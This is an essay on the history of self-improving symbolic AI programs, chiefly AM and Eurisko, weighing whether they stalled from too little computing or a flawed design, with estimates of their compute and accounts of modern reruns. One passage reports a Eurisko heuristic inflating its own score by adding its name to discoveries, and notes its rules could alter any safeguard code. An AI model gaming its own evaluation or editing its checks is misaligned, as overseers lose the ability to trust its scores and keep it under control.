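# Why symbolic self-improving programs stalled: too little computing, or the wrong design?

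## What were the self-improving symbolic systems, and how did they stall?

In symbolic artificial intelligence (AI), a program works on explicit rules and data structures that people can read and have mostly written by hand. This approach dominated AI research from the 1950s into the 1980s. From the 1970s to the 1990s, several groups, mostly at American universities, built symbolic programs that could inspect their own rules, and a few of these programs could also rewrite them. In the bolder projects, at least, researchers hoped that a program's improvements would help it improve further, but no program kept improving for long.

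Programs of this kind usually solve a problem by search, generating candidate solutions, or steps towards one, and testing them. The number of candidates can be enormous. In Traveller, a science-fiction wargame, players design a fleet of warships on a fixed budget. The Stanford computer scientist Douglas Lenat, in *EURISKO* (1983), counted about 50 parameters for each ship, with roughly ten values apiece. That gives about 10⁵⁰ designs for a single ship, and the player must also decide how many ships to build. No computer can try them all, so the program needs heuristics, rules of thumb that guide a search without guaranteeing success. Lenat (1983), in *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search*, gives the example of a commuter's rule that the expressway gets crowded after 8 a.m., which is useful even though it is sometimes wrong.

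A program can also hold a description of its own rules, or of the control procedure that determines what it does next, and reason about that description or change it. Computer scientists call this reflection. In his MIT doctoral thesis, *Procedural Reflection in Programming Languages*, Brian Cantwell Smith (1982) required that a running program be able to obtain a full description of the state of its own reasoning, alter that description, and then continue according to the altered version. He also required that the program be able to describe and alter the procedures that make these changes in the same way, to any depth.

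### AM: discovery from an agenda

Lenat completed AM (Automated Mathematician) as his doctoral thesis in 1976. It started with 115 concepts, chiefly from elementary set theory, and its only goal was to find more. *AM article for AI Handbook* (Lenat, 1979) describes each concept as a record with 25 kinds of slot, including definitions, examples, generalisations, specialisations, conjectures, and a "worth" score (800 for prime numbers). A new concept started with most of its slots blank, and AM worked only by filling in blank slots.

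AM kept an agenda of tasks, such as "fill in examples of primes". Each task came with reasons for doing it, which together determined its numerical rating. AM took the task with the highest rating, collected the heuristics that might help with it, ran them, and went back to the agenda. The reasons also determined how much time and memory the task could use before AM dropped it. Running a heuristic could fill in a slot, create a new concept, or add tasks to the agenda. A heuristic that added a task had to supply the reasons for it. AM found relevant heuristics through the concepts Lenat had attached them to. Each concept also inherited the heuristics of the more general concepts above it, since a method for finding examples of any activity would also work for a particular activity.

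AM reached the natural numbers by weakening its test for set equality. To find examples of equality, it ran the test on randomly chosen pairs of objects, and nearly all of them failed. One of its heuristics was that if ten times as many objects fail a test as pass it, a weaker version of the test may be more interesting. AM therefore weakened equality in several ways, and one of the results amounted to "has the same length as", from which it built up numbers and then arithmetic.

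A surviving trace shows how AM arrived at prime numbers. Multiplication had a high rating at the time, so AM looked for examples of the related concept "divisors of" and found 26 in 9.2 seconds. It then applied a heuristic that favoured extreme cases and looked for numbers with very few divisors. It found none with zero divisors, only the number 1 with one, 24 numbers with two, and 11 with three. All 11 were perfect squares. AM made new concepts of the numbers with two divisors and those with three. It took the square roots of the three-divisor numbers, found that each root had exactly two divisors, and raised the ratings of everything involved. The human user then renamed "Numbers-with-2-divisors" to "Primes".

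In a couple of hours AM defined about 300 concepts, half of them well known to mathematicians, and it conjectured that every number has a unique prime factorisation, but it could not prove anything. Lenat also tried alternating the best task with one picked at random. This made AM only two times slower, but the person watching could no longer believe in it as a rational researcher. Much of AM's apparent intelligence therefore came from the order in which it did things.

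Johnson (1984), in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, a magazine-style account that draws on an interview with Lenat, reports that after some 200 discoveries AM turned to concepts such as numbers that are both odd and even. The share of its new concepts that proved useful, which Lenat called the hit rate, fell from 62.5% to below 10%. Lenat blamed the fixed stock of heuristics, which suited sets better than numbers. He put their number at around 250, while Russell Greiner, who worked with him on the successor program, gives 350 in *Overview of EURISKO* (1981). AM could not fix this itself. Greiner pointed out that it could not reason about the functions that computed interestingness, ran the agenda or executed a task, let alone change them.

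### Eurisko: rules that could change rules

Lenat conceived Eurisko in 1976 as the remedy. He hypothesized that AM already contained what a program needs to invent heuristics, because inventing a heuristic is a special case of inventing a concept. The only real change would be to recode each heuristic, which had been a block of code in the programming language Lisp, as a concept with its own slots. Heuristics that worked on the slots of concepts could then work on one another. Lenat later admitted that this was much harder than he had expected.

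Eurisko stored everything as a "unit", a named record with slots. The energy gun in Traveller was a unit, as was each heuristic, and units also described the kinds of slot. A unit could have two scores, each from 0 to 1000. The energy gun's Worth fell from 500 to 100 after dozens of simulated battles in which ships with enough armour were immune to it. Its MyWorth, which measured how useful the record itself had been to Eurisko, fell from 500 to 400 because time spent on analogies between this gun and other weapons had produced nothing useful.

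Eurisko's control loop was also a unit. Eurisko ran three nested versions of the loop, each of which selected something to work on, executed it, and then ran a post-mortem. The outermost loop picked a topic, such as games or number theory, each with its own agenda. The middle loop picked a task within that topic, and the innermost picked heuristics to run for that task. In the post-mortem on a task, Eurisko recorded how long the work had taken and how many rules had succeeded, and decided whether to put the task back on the agenda.

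Lenat's account of a heuristic labelled H12 shows most clearly how one rule could change another. H12 had a long record of use, and a second heuristic recommended trying to generalise any operator with a long record of success, so Eurisko put a task to generalise H12 on its agenda. When it reached the task, it replaced an AND with an OR in the condition that first checked whether H12 was relevant. The new version passed this check much more often but was truly relevant no more often than before, so Eurisko deleted it. Eurisko then wrote several new heuristics, any of which would have prevented the mistake. It gave each only some chance of taking effect and tracked how well it did. One of the heuristics that survived was a rule against replacing AND with OR in the conditions of heuristics.

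Another early product, H59, rose almost to the maximum Worth because it added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever a highly rated conjecture appeared. Lenat needed some time to work this out. Eurisko's rules had access to all of the program's code, including any safeguard he might write, so he eventually set aside a small protected portion that the rest of the program could not modify.

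The control loop was the most important part for self-improvement, since a better loop would have improved every later search, but Eurisko failed outright at improving it. Lenat wrote that he had first represented control explicitly so that the program could modify its own control code, "but this has always resulted in bugs". In the same sentence he attributed the failure to "an inadequate mastery of programming, of models of learning, and so on". He does not say how many attempts there were or describe any of the bugs, so we cannot tell from his account whether more attempts would have helped.

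Having the loop in readable form was still useful in smaller ways. Eurisko could explain to a user what it was doing and detect when it was probably stuck in an infinite loop. It could also make adjustments within the scheme. In one run, it split the games agenda into one for Traveller and one for all other games, then merged them days later when the Traveller tasks ran out. Eurisko also edited its ordinary code. After finding that one of Lisp's equality tests was a faster, narrower version of another, it substituted one for the other in parts of its program. Most of these changes were useless or harmful, but a few were improvements.

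People did much of the improving. Greiner wrote in 1981 that the user was still responsible for almost all significant changes to the system, and that he expected Eurisko to start improving itself soon. Eurisko's best-known success came that July, when a fleet it had designed won the national Traveller tournament. Lenat's side had entered 146 units by hand for the task, and every morning, after about twelve hours of machine time, Lenat weeded out heuristics he thought invalid and rewarded those he liked. He gave himself 60 percent of the credit for the win and Eurisko 40 percent. Nearly all of this record comes from Lenat and people close to him, who had little reason to play the program down, so their admissions of failure are easier to trust than their success stories.

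### Soar, PRODIGY, 3-Lisp, FOL and Cyc

Other well-known systems of the period had narrower aims. Soar began in the early 1980s as an architecture for solving many kinds of problems by many methods, according to *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (2022). Its original learning mechanism, chunking, saves the result of problem solving as a new rule, so Soar can skip that work next time. Soar has since gained other forms of learning and memory, but its developers added them.

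PRODIGY was a planning program with several learning modules, built at Carnegie Mellon University. *Explanation-Based Learning* (Minton, Carbonell and colleagues, 1989) describes how it analysed its successful decisions, costly failures and unforeseen clashes between goals, and turned the explanations into rules for controlling later searches. *Planning and Learning in PRODIGY* (Carbonell, Etzioni and colleagues, 1995) gives the single goal of all this learning as improving the problem solver's performance in its search for solutions. This was a limited form of self-improvement, because neither chunking nor PRODIGY's control rules redesigned the process that produced them.

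3-Lisp and FOL supported reflection but left people to decide how to use it. Smith built 3-Lisp, a dialect of Lisp, to meet his own conditions. He defined it as an infinite tower of processes, each running the one below, and then showed that a finite machine could implement it. It had no heuristics or scores to direct it toward improving anything. FOL, described in Weyhrauch's *Prolegomena to a Theory of Formal Reasoning* (1978), was a conversational system for building logical proofs. It linked a theory to its metatheory, a second theory about the sentences and proofs of the first, and could use results from the metatheory to add new rules of deduction. In *Checking Proofs in the Metamathematics of First Order Logic*, Aiello and Weyhrauch looked forward to systems that could formally discuss how they reason, a much more modest goal than systems that continually improve their reasoning.

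When Lenat started Cyc in 1984, he postponed self-improvement. People would first enter an enormous body of everyday knowledge by hand, and the program would do more of its own learning once it had enough to build on.

### What it means to stall

Self-improvement is open-ended when each gain makes further gains possible, with no fixed end point. Eurisko was the most direct attempt at this. AM was an earlier attempt at open-ended discovery, but its rules for discovering were fixed. A self-improving system stalls when running it longer stops yielding useful changes. A stalled program can still produce output. AM, for example, kept producing concepts after the proportion of useful ones had collapsed.

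AM is a clear example of a program that ran out of discoveries. A program that learns rules can also stall by slowing down. It has to check every rule it has learned against each new situation, and if the checking takes more time than the rules save, learning makes the program slower. Soar and PRODIGY were vulnerable to this slowdown because they accumulate rules by design.

A system may also improve only as long as people keep adding knowledge to it. Cyc was designed with this dependence from the start, but it was already visible in AM. In 1979, with Eurisko under way, Lenat compared the couple of hours a person needs to add a new concept by hand with the time the program would waste mastering it alone, and concluded that adding it by hand is almost always faster. Four years later, in his second paper on heuristics, he called extracting knowledge from experts a bottleneck and hoped that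 programs like Eurisko would eventually learn some of the needed heuristics on their own.

There are two main explanations of why these systems stalled. The compute-scarcity explanation is that they had too little computation and data to keep improving. The architectural-error explanation is that their design would have made them stall at any scale.

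## What does each explanation claim?

Both explanations appeared in an early form in an exchange at Stanford in May 1976, the year Lenat finished AM. Hans Moravec, a doctoral student working on computer vision, wrote an essay blaming AI's slow progress on a shortage of processing power. His adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, answered with a page of objections. They were arguing about AI as a whole rather than self-improving programs, but they too disagreed over whether the field needed faster machines or better ideas.

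### Moravec and McCarthy

Moravec (1976), in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, estimated that the computers in AI laboratories were about a million times less powerful than a human brain. He based this partly on vision. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, and he took the visual cortex to be thick enough for a thousand successive layers, each performing one simple operation such as detecting edges. The eye handles about ten images a second, so the visual system performs some 10,000 operations a second, each on a whole million-point image. The PDP-10, a standard mainframe in AI laboratories, needed 160 seconds for one such operation, which made it 1.6 million times too slow. Moravec cut this to 100,000 because a program need not apply every operation to every part of a picture. He then compared how quickly a brain and a computer can change state, assuming 40 billion neurons that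 each switch up to a thousand times a second, and again got a factor of about a million. He added that programs in interpreted Lisp would need 10 to 100 times as many machines.

Moravec thought the shortage of computing power was distorting AI research. He compared the problem to flight, which is very hard without a good ratio of power to weight, and where engineers do best to refine their wings once they have some poor aeroplanes to learn from. He claimed that AI researchers already knew brute-force solutions to most of their problems but lacked the computing power to run them, so they spent their time looking for more efficient methods that might not exist. With more power they could test rival schemes against each other, and each gain would improve the tools they were using. He predicted that fast hardware would start a kind of self-improvement, in which the programs along the way would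 be "inefficient kludges busily contributing to their own improvement".

He expected such hardware within ten years, at a cost of about a million dollars, which was much too optimistic. By *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), his estimate of the brain's power had grown a hundredfold since the 1970s, and he expected a $1,000 computer to match it by about 2030. In the original essay, Moravec also wrote that computers had been improving by a factor of ten every five years while AI's results remained "embarrassingly sparse". He took this to mean that the gap was still enormous, but a sceptic could take it to mean that speed was not the problem. In 2004 he recalled that the machines AI researchers actually used had been stuck at about a million instructions a second for twenty years. If so, the sparse results are much weaker evidence for the sceptic's view.

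Moravec wanted a million-fold increase in processing power. McCarthy (1976), in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec*, saw no guarantee that even a billion-fold increase would produce human-level intelligence with the ideas of the time. He also thought that existing computers could reach human-level intelligence, and perhaps human-level vision, if programmed well enough. He offered no argument for either claim, and he conceded that the shortest path to AI might well include the increase Moravec wanted.

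McCarthy called the brute-force claim "simply false", arguing that if researchers knew a brute-force solution to vision, they could demonstrate it on a single picture. By Moravec's own figures, fully processing one image would take a thousand operations at 160 seconds each, for a total of 160,000 seconds, or a little under two days. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time, and a newer model of the PDP-10 would need only about nine hours.

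This is a good test of whether a finished method is merely slow. It is a weaker answer to Moravec's other point, that researchers need computing power to find the method. Someone who waits two days for each picture cannot compare many methods. Waiting longer also doesn't make up for a shortage of memory, and Moravec's figure of 160 seconds assumed that the machine could store the picture.

In *WHAT IS ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE?*, McCarthy (2007) still maintained that the computers of thirty years earlier were fast enough "if only we knew how to program them". He reasoned that a program can do only what its designers understand well enough to write down. If a program needs a great deal of computation to match a person at some task, he thought, its designers have not understood how to do the task efficiently. He believed that an AI system might one day raise its own intelligence by thinking about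 AI, but that the field was not yet advanced enough for this to begin. By that standard, Eurisko was premature. McCarthy did not reject symbolic AI, however. He had proposed that programs store their knowledge as sentences of logic, and he expected new ideas to make that approach work.

Moravec also came to blame the design. In *PEER COMMENTARY ON MORAVEC'S PAPER*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) objected that many researchers had deliberately chosen problems they thought were limited by knowledge, not processing. Moravec replied that McCarthy and other pioneers had made "a giant mistake" in thinking they could reach full intelligence by copying only the conscious surface of human thought. He wrote that most of our intuition is unconscious and needs both trillions of operations a second and a vast store of accumulated knowledge. He also granted that other bottlenecks would appear if a few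 researchers suddenly received an enormous amount of computing power.

Moravec's case was strongest for perception. In *Ripples and Puddles*, he allowed that the view that hardware is sufficient and only concepts are missing "can seem plausible for reasoning", but called it preposterous for sensing. AM and Eurisko did no sensing. They worked on mathematical concepts, fleet designs and their own rules, so an estimate based on the retina is little help in judging how much computing they needed.

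### The Bitter Lesson

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) is the best-known modern statement of the case for computation. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argues that the cost of computation falls exponentially, yet most researchers work as if the amount available to them were fixed. If it were, giving a program more human knowledge would be almost the only way to improve it. But in slightly more time than a typical project takes, far more computation becomes available, and methods that can use it outperform the others. Researchers could pursue both approaches, but Sutton thinks few do, because time spent on one is time taken from the other, people become attached to their approach, and built-in knowledge tends to complicate a program in ways that make it harder for it to use more computation.

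His examples come from four fields. In chess and Go, massive search, later joined by learning through self-play, beat programs built around human understanding of the game. In a speech recognition competition of the 1970s, statistical methods that did much more computation beat programs containing hand-coded knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. Early vision programs looked for edges and simple solid shapes that their designers had chosen. Neural networks, which adjust millions of numerical connections to fit examples, have since replaced them and perform much better. Sutton draws four observations from this history:

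1. AI researchers have often tried to build knowledge into their programs.
2. This always helps in the short term, and the researcher finds it satisfying.
3. In the long run it "plateaus and even inhibits further progress".
4. The breakthrough eventually comes from an opposing approach that scales up computation through search and learning.

He ends by recommending that researchers favour methods that keep improving as computation grows. Search and learning are the two that seem to do so without limit. He also recommends that researchers stop looking for simple ways to describe the contents of minds, such as our ideas of space or objects, because these contents are endlessly complex. Instead, they should build in only "meta-methods" that can discover such content for themselves.

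Sutton's essay can support two claims about the old symbolic systems. The weak claim is that their designs lacked only compute. KDnuggets' *Compute Goes Brrr* (2020) comes close to this in its summary of Sutton, which credits progress mainly to applying more compute to simple search and learning algorithms "we already have". AM and Eurisko were search programs, so a reader could easily conclude that they too needed only faster machines. Some of Sutton's sentences encourage this conclusion. He calls the falling cost of computation the ultimate reason for his lesson and writes that leveraging computation is the only thing that matters in the long run.

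The strong claim is that hand-built knowledge plateaus, and that only search and learning can turn growing compute into growing ability. This fits the essay better. If the third observation is right, a faster machine will not get a program that depends on hand-built knowledge past that plateau, and according to the fourth, success comes from an opposing approach. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel also reads the essay this way in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*. He takes the lesson to be that we should find techniques that use compute effectively and scalably, rather than use as much of it as possible.

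The strong claim is therefore partly about design, because it faults the old designs for being unable to use more computation at any scale. Citing the essay to show that Eurisko only needed a bigger computer contradicts its argument. But the claim is also about compute, because Sutton's preferred methods won only once massive computation became available.

Eurisko is harder to place in Sutton's distinction. He wants programs that "can discover like we can", and Eurisko was an attempt at that, since it searched for new heuristics as well as new facts. But it also depended on hand-written units and heuristics and on Lenat's weeding. To apply the strong claim to Eurisko, we have to add that the hand-written part limited what the searching part could find, which Sutton does not discuss. His examples all concern how well programs perform tasks that people set, and he reports the plateaus without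 measuring them.

### Replies to Sutton

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within a week in *A Better Lesson* (2019), arguing that the successes Sutton celebrates contain a great deal of human design. Convolutional neural networks label images well partly because people designed them to recognise an object wherever it appears in the picture. A network that had to learn this from scratch would need many orders of magnitude more computation. People also choose the network's structure and training method for most problems, and they still supply knowledge when they assemble and label huge sets of training images.

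Brooks gave an example of what can go wrong when designers leave something out. A network trained for autonomous driving read a stop sign with pieces of tape on it as a 45 mph speed limit sign. People do not make this mistake, because they know stop signs are red and speed limit signs are white. The network had no built-in way to work out an object's real colour from the colours reaching the camera, and it had not learned one from tens of millions of training images.

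Brooks's other objections were about the resources needed. Many of the new networks were too expensive for any but very large companies to train, chips were improving more slowly, and a self-driving car's computers used about 2,500 watts, compared with 20 for a human brain. Special-purpose chips could save power, but they would tie the hardware to particular kinds of network, and designing them would also take human ingenuity. He concluded that we should compare everything each approach requires, including all the human ingenuity.

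Sutton had already partly answered the point about design. He wrote that modern vision networks use convolution and certain kinds of invariance, so he was not claiming that successful programs contain no human ideas. A reader commenting on Brooks's post suggested that good built-in knowledge rules out wrong solutions without ruling out right ones. Telling a network that objects can appear anywhere does this, but a hand-written list of features to look for may exclude better ones that its author never thought of.

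Sutton gave a more general answer in *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 interview with Patel. He said that starting with human knowledge and adding scalable methods later need not be a bad plan, but in practice it always has been, because people get locked into the knowledge approach. He admitted that he was speculating about the reason. Convolution also appears to be an exception to "always", since people designed it and it helped the networks that learned the rest.

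Brooks is right, I think it fair to conclude, that human design never left the picture.

But none of his examples is a program built on hand-written knowledge that kept improving as it got more computing power, and only such a program would overturn Sutton's third observation. His points about cost concern where AI should go next and do little to explain why the older programs stalled.

The physicist and writer Michael Nielsen objected that saying general methods "ultimately" win gives no date, so researchers cannot use the claim to predict what will work best over the next five or ten years. Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, combined massive search with about 8,000 features for judging positions, many of them based on expert knowledge. The later program AlphaZero learned chess from the rules alone by playing itself. Nielsen guessed that AlphaZero's method would have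 lost badly to Deep Blue on 1997 hardware, though he said he had no evidence for this. If he is right, a design that is better in the long run can still be the wrong choice for the computers available at the time.

McCarthy treated heavy computation as a sign that designers did not yet understand a task, and he expected better understanding to make the computation unnecessary. But Sutton thinks that much of what minds contain cannot be understood in a compact way. The success of search and learning in Go favours Sutton's view of what would work first, but it does not prove that McCarthy's more efficient program is impossible.

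### Two counterfactuals

We can make the dispute more exact by asking what would have happened if only one thing had been different. In one case, an old program keeps its design but has modern computing power and data. In the other, researchers of the period have a different design but still use their own machines. Together with what actually happened and the case where both change, this gives four combinations.

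| | Computing and data of the period | Modern computing and data |
|---|---|---|
| **Old design** | Both explanations: the program stalls, as it did. | Compute-scarcity: it keeps improving. Architectural-error: it stalls again, perhaps after producing more. |
| **Different design** | Compute-scarcity: it stalls too. Architectural-error: it keeps improving, though slowly. | Both explanations: lasting improvement is possible. |

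The explanations contradict each other most directly in the upper-right cell. The predictions in the lower-left cell depend on taking each explanation as a claim about the main obstacle, because an old design could have been hopeless at any scale while the machines of the period were also too weak to run any better one.

McCarthy's 1976 comments match the architectural-error predictions in both disputed cells. He doubted that more power would be enough for existing ideas, and he thought better programs could succeed on existing machines. Moravec expected existing approaches to progress with more power, and thought better theory could eventually succeed too, but more slowly. Sutton's strong claim matches the architectural-error explanation in the upper-right cell, where the old design stalls again, and the compute-scarcity explanation in the lower-left, where the better design lacks the computation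 it needs. If that claim is right, the old systems needed both a better design and more computation.

Each explanation also needs limits, or it becomes true by definition. With unlimited computation, a program could try every possible set of rules, so "enough compute" has to mean an amount that someone could provide. Similarly, McCarthy's "well enough programmed" covers any program that would have worked, whether or not anyone could have written it. To test the architectural-error explanation in the lower-left cell, we need a particular design that researchers of the period could have built.

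A program has stalled when more running time no longer helps it, and a faster processor mostly does the same work as a longer run. Supporters of the compute-scarcity explanation therefore have to argue that the old runs were far too short, or that memory or data was the limit. The runs may have been too short. On a machine a million times faster, one of Eurisko's twelve-hour nights would equal about 1,400 years on the original. A program that found nothing new for a week might still find something in that time, but supporters of the explanation would need a reason to expect it.

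Running an old program on a modern computer is the obvious way to fill the upper-right cell. A fair test would require leaving the program's design unchanged, doing no more weeding and correcting than Lenat did, and supplying data the program could use. Eurisko could read only units in its own format, and writing thousands more by hand would add human labour as well as data. A second stall would then be strong evidence against the compute-scarcity explanation, and continued improvement would be equally strong evidence against the claim that the design was bound to fail.

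## How much computing did these systems have, and what do reruns show?

Lenat ran AM on SUMEX, a PDP-10 mainframe at Stanford shared by many researchers. It had 256K words of memory, a little over a megabyte. Interlisp, the dialect of Lisp he used, took up 140K of those words before AM had stored any concepts, though it also provided 256K words of "shadow space" for compiled code. The programmer white-flame quotes these figures from Lenat's thesis in *Douglas Lenat's AM from SAIL archives circa 1977*.

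For the Traveller work, Eurisko ran on the Xerox 1100, a personal Lisp computer nicknamed the Dolphin and usually sold with two megabytes of memory. By 1983 Lenat had used 1,300 hours of processor time on fleet design, letting the program run overnight on one or more of these machines. A simulated battle took between 2 and 30 minutes, so Eurisko could have fought at most 39,000 battles if each took 2 minutes, or 2,600 if each took 30. Chip design took about ten times as much computing, or roughly a year and a half of continuous running on one machine. About one in every 500 plausible candidate devices was interesting. In mathematics, Eurisko considered about a thousand new concepts in 500 hours.

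### Why the machines stayed slow

These computers were slow even for their time. Moravec (1998), in *Power and Presence*, argues that this was because the money AI researchers could spend on each machine fell as fast as computing became cheaper. In the mid-1960s, defence funding gave them access to supercomputers costing $10 million. In the 1970s they had only $1 million machines, in the early 1980s $100,000 minicomputers, and by the end of that decade $10,000 workstations. The number of computers grew greatly, but the power available to any one program stayed at about one million instructions per second (MIPS) from 1960 to 1990. Moravec (2000), in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, adds that weapons laboratories kept buying new supercomputers while AI "limped for a decade on old hardware". Chess was the main visible exception, because its prestige attracted computer companies and designers of special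 machines.

Moravec's numbers are rounded. A slow processor also mattered less for a discovery program, which could run all night on a cheap personal machine, than for a robot, which had to react in time to avoid collisions.

Xerox PARC's *Dolphin/KL-10 Benchmark* (1981) shows that a fast shared computer could lose its advantage when many people were using it. Researchers ran part of a large AI program on a Dolphin and on a KL-10, a faster model of the PDP-10. The Dolphin took 145 seconds. The KL-10 took 84 seconds when almost nobody else was using it, but 905 seconds when it was busy. Xerox made the Dolphin and had an interest in the result, though the researchers timed both machines with a stopwatch.

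### Eurisko's budget in modern terms

At one million instructions a second, 1,300 hours comes to about 4.7 trillion instructions. A modern processor core running ten billion instructions a second would execute them in about eight minutes.

 

The Dolphin probably ran fewer than a million instructions a second. *Characteristics of the Xerox 1100 Machines* lists 180 nanoseconds per microinstruction, or over five million a second, but the machine built each Lisp instruction from these smaller steps. A more useful measure is the time to refer to a variable, which Masinter and Gabriel (1982), in *Lisp Evaluation and Timing*, considered the closest guide to a machine's MIPS rating. This took very roughly 5 microseconds on the Dolphin, or 200,000 references a second, against 0.5 to 1 microsecond on a DEC 2060, which had a KL-10 processor. They expected revisions to cut the Dolphin's time to 2 or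 3 microseconds.

Tests of whole programs give a wider range. In Xerox PARC's test, the Dolphin used about 1.5 to 2.2 times as much processor time as the KL-10. A month later, Doug Appelt of the research institute SRI passed on timings showing that a natural-language program took about eleven times as long on a Dolphin as on a 2060. The table converts each result into instructions, assuming the KL-10 ran one to two million a second, as its variable references suggest.

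| Basis for the Dolphin's speed | Million instructions a second | Total in 1,300 hours | Time on a modern core |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed round figure | 1 | 4.7 trillion | 8 minutes |
| Variable references, Masinter and Gabriel | 0.2 | 0.9 trillion | 1.5 minutes |
| The same, after the expected revisions | 0.3 to 0.5 | 1.6 to 2.3 trillion | 3 to 4 minutes |
| Large AI program, Xerox PARC | 0.5 to 1.3 | 2.2 to 6.1 trillion | 4 to 10 minutes |
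| Natural-language program, Appelt | 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.4 to 0.9 trillion | 40 to 90 seconds |

The best single correction therefore reduces eight minutes to about a minute and a half, and even the most generous figure gives only ten.

On some work the Dolphin was also much slower than the computer AM had used. In *Dolphin timings*, the Stanford computer scientist Vaughan Pratt (1981) reported that a small program for differentiating algebraic expressions took 160 milliseconds on a Dolphin and 6.6 on SUMEX, a factor of 24. The comparison is harsh on the Dolphin because the program constantly created new list cells, which was notoriously slow on that machine at the time, and because the two machines ran different dialects of Lisp. Two days later, Pratt apologised for his tone and for getting some other ratios wrong.

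Even by Pratt's ratio, Eurisko's 500 hours on mathematics equalled about 20 hours on SUMEX, roughly ten times the couple of hours AM took to define its 300 concepts. Eurisko rated 200 of its thousand new concepts interesting, and people who inspected them agreed. Roughly 150 of AM's concepts were well known to mathematicians. Ten times the computing did not bring ten times the discoveries, though the comparison is loose because the programs differed, "interesting" and "well known" are different standards, and Eurisko spent about a quarter of its time trying to invent heuristics and kinds of slot.

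### The recovered programs

For decades, anyone who wanted to repeat this work had to rebuild it. Lenat later said, when asked, that he had kept no copy of AM or Eurisko. Ken Haase reimplemented Eurisko as Cyrano at MIT in the 1980s. But rebuilding a program changes its design, so Cyrano cannot show what the original would have done with more computing. In *Discovery Systems*, Haase (1987) observed that no generation of automated super-mathematicians had followed AM.

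The original source code for AM and Eurisko turned up in November 2023, shortly after Lenat's death. White_Flame (2023), in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*, describes rereading a passage of the thesis in which Lenat named AM's files and told readers who wanted to steal the program to take all four. Searching for those names led to SAILDART, a public archive of files from Stanford's AI laboratory. Lenat's directories there, which had been password-protected while he was alive, held AM, Eurisko and files relating to Traveller.

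Another programmer, known as seveno4, then ran Eurisko in Medley, the last version of Interlisp, with "almost no changes", according to White_Flame. Several of Interlisp's original developers have been reviving Medley since 2020. *The Medley Interlisp Project*, by Young, Masinter and colleagues, explains that Xerox's machines carried out Interlisp's instructions in microcode, while Medley carries them out on an ordinary computer using a program written in C. This loses some speed. If each old instruction takes twenty modern ones, all the computing Eurisko did for Traveller would take between half an hour and two and a half hours, and a week on one core would still equal at least a decade on a Dolphin.

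So a long run, the decisive test of the compute-scarcity explanation, would cost little, but no one appears to have published one. The repository for the runnable copy of Lenat's Eurisko has instructions for compiling, starting and stopping it, but no results. The Medley project's page *What people are saying* mentions a video of Eurisko running, which shows that it works but not what it finds after a week. White-flame's repository for AM has no report of a run, and it contains a warning that one of the main files is much newer than the others and may be the wrong version.

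### The Logic Theorist

A better documented rerun is of a much older program, the Logic Theorist, which Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon created in 1955 and 1956 to prove theorems from Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica*. It searched for a chain of substitutions and deductions connecting a theorem to the axioms, or to theorems it had already proved. In 1957 it proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in the book's second chapter.

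Shrager (2026), in *Executable Archaeology*, ran a version of the program published in 1963 by RAND, the research organisation where it began. He wrote a new interpreter for its extinct programming language and left more than 99% of the program's code unchanged. It proved 16 of the 23 theorems he tried, but failed to prove, among others, that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. The whole run took a few seconds on a laptop, and Shrager estimates it would have taken hours on the original computer.

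The speed did not help with the failures, because Shrager kept a limit on effort. After 20,000 interpreter steps, the program could finish its current search but could not begin another subproblem. He reports no run with a larger limit, and does not say whether the failed attempts hit this limit or had nothing left to try. More computing could help only in the first case. A run with a limit a hundred times higher should take only minutes.

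Even if that rescued all seven, we would learn little about self-improvement. The Logic Theorist builds on its own results, and used one theorem it had proved to help prove another, but its methods of proof never change.

### What a bare rerun would miss

Shrager's experience also shows that a faulty rerun can look like a stall. Once his interpreter stopped crashing, the program proved trivial theorems, failed at others that should have been easy, and fell into runaway recursions. Because it was supposed to explore and backtrack, he could not easily tell a bad search from a bug. One of the last bugs was in the function that copied lists, which he fixed by comparing his version with punched cards from 1962. Anyone who runs Eurisko for a week and sees nothing useful will have to rule out the same kind of error.

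Eurisko's rules also complicate a rerun because many of them depend on time. The program set time limits for its tasks, and a rule was expected to run for about a minute. On a computer thousands of times faster, it would be defensible either to keep the original limits or to shorten them in proportion to the speedup, but these would be different experiments. Keeping the limits would allow far deeper searches, while shortening them would reproduce many of the old shallow ones.

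Lenat's own contribution is the largest thing missing from the reruns. He supplied the first fleet, about twenty large ships, close to what the game's designers thought was best. Eurisko moved away from it to a fleet of 96 mostly small, heavily armoured ships with many minor weapons. In the 1981 final, Lenat explained to his opponent that one tiny ship, almost impossible to hit, could hold the line while the rest of the fleet withdrew for repairs, as often as necessary. The opponent did some calculations and surrendered. The organisers then changed the rules, and Eurisko used some of the general heuristics it had learned to design a very different fleet, which won in 1982.

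Lenat's 60/40 split of the credit covers more than this. He wrote that Eurisko came up with all the innovative designs and recognised the value of most of them. He recognised the rest and caught faulty rules that would have wasted "inordinate amounts of time" before Eurisko corrected them. By that account, catching the rules saved computing time, and a long enough run should manage without him. But he also wrote that neither he nor Eurisko could have won alone, which suggests that he contributed something that extra machine time would not replace.

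If Eurisko stalled in a rerun without any weeding, the cause could be its design or the loss of Lenat's judgement. Telling which would require a second run in which a person did the weeding.

That second run would be hard to do faithfully. Lenat would have done about a hundred morning reviews over the 1,300 hours. At the speeds in the table, and ignoring emulation overhead, a modern core would reach the next review within about six seconds. Keeping to his schedule for a week would require more than 100,000 reviews, far more than an experimenter would have time to do.

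## Why did AM and Eurisko run out of discoveries?

Without a long rerun of either program, the best evidence on why they stalled comes from people who studied them at the time. Lenat first blamed AM's fixed stock of heuristics. By 1983, after years of work on Eurisko, he thought the form in which AM stored its concepts was at least as much to blame. He developed this view with John Seely Brown of Xerox PARC. Their 1984 article, *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, gave representation a "crucial and unique role" in forming theories.

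### Short pieces of Lisp

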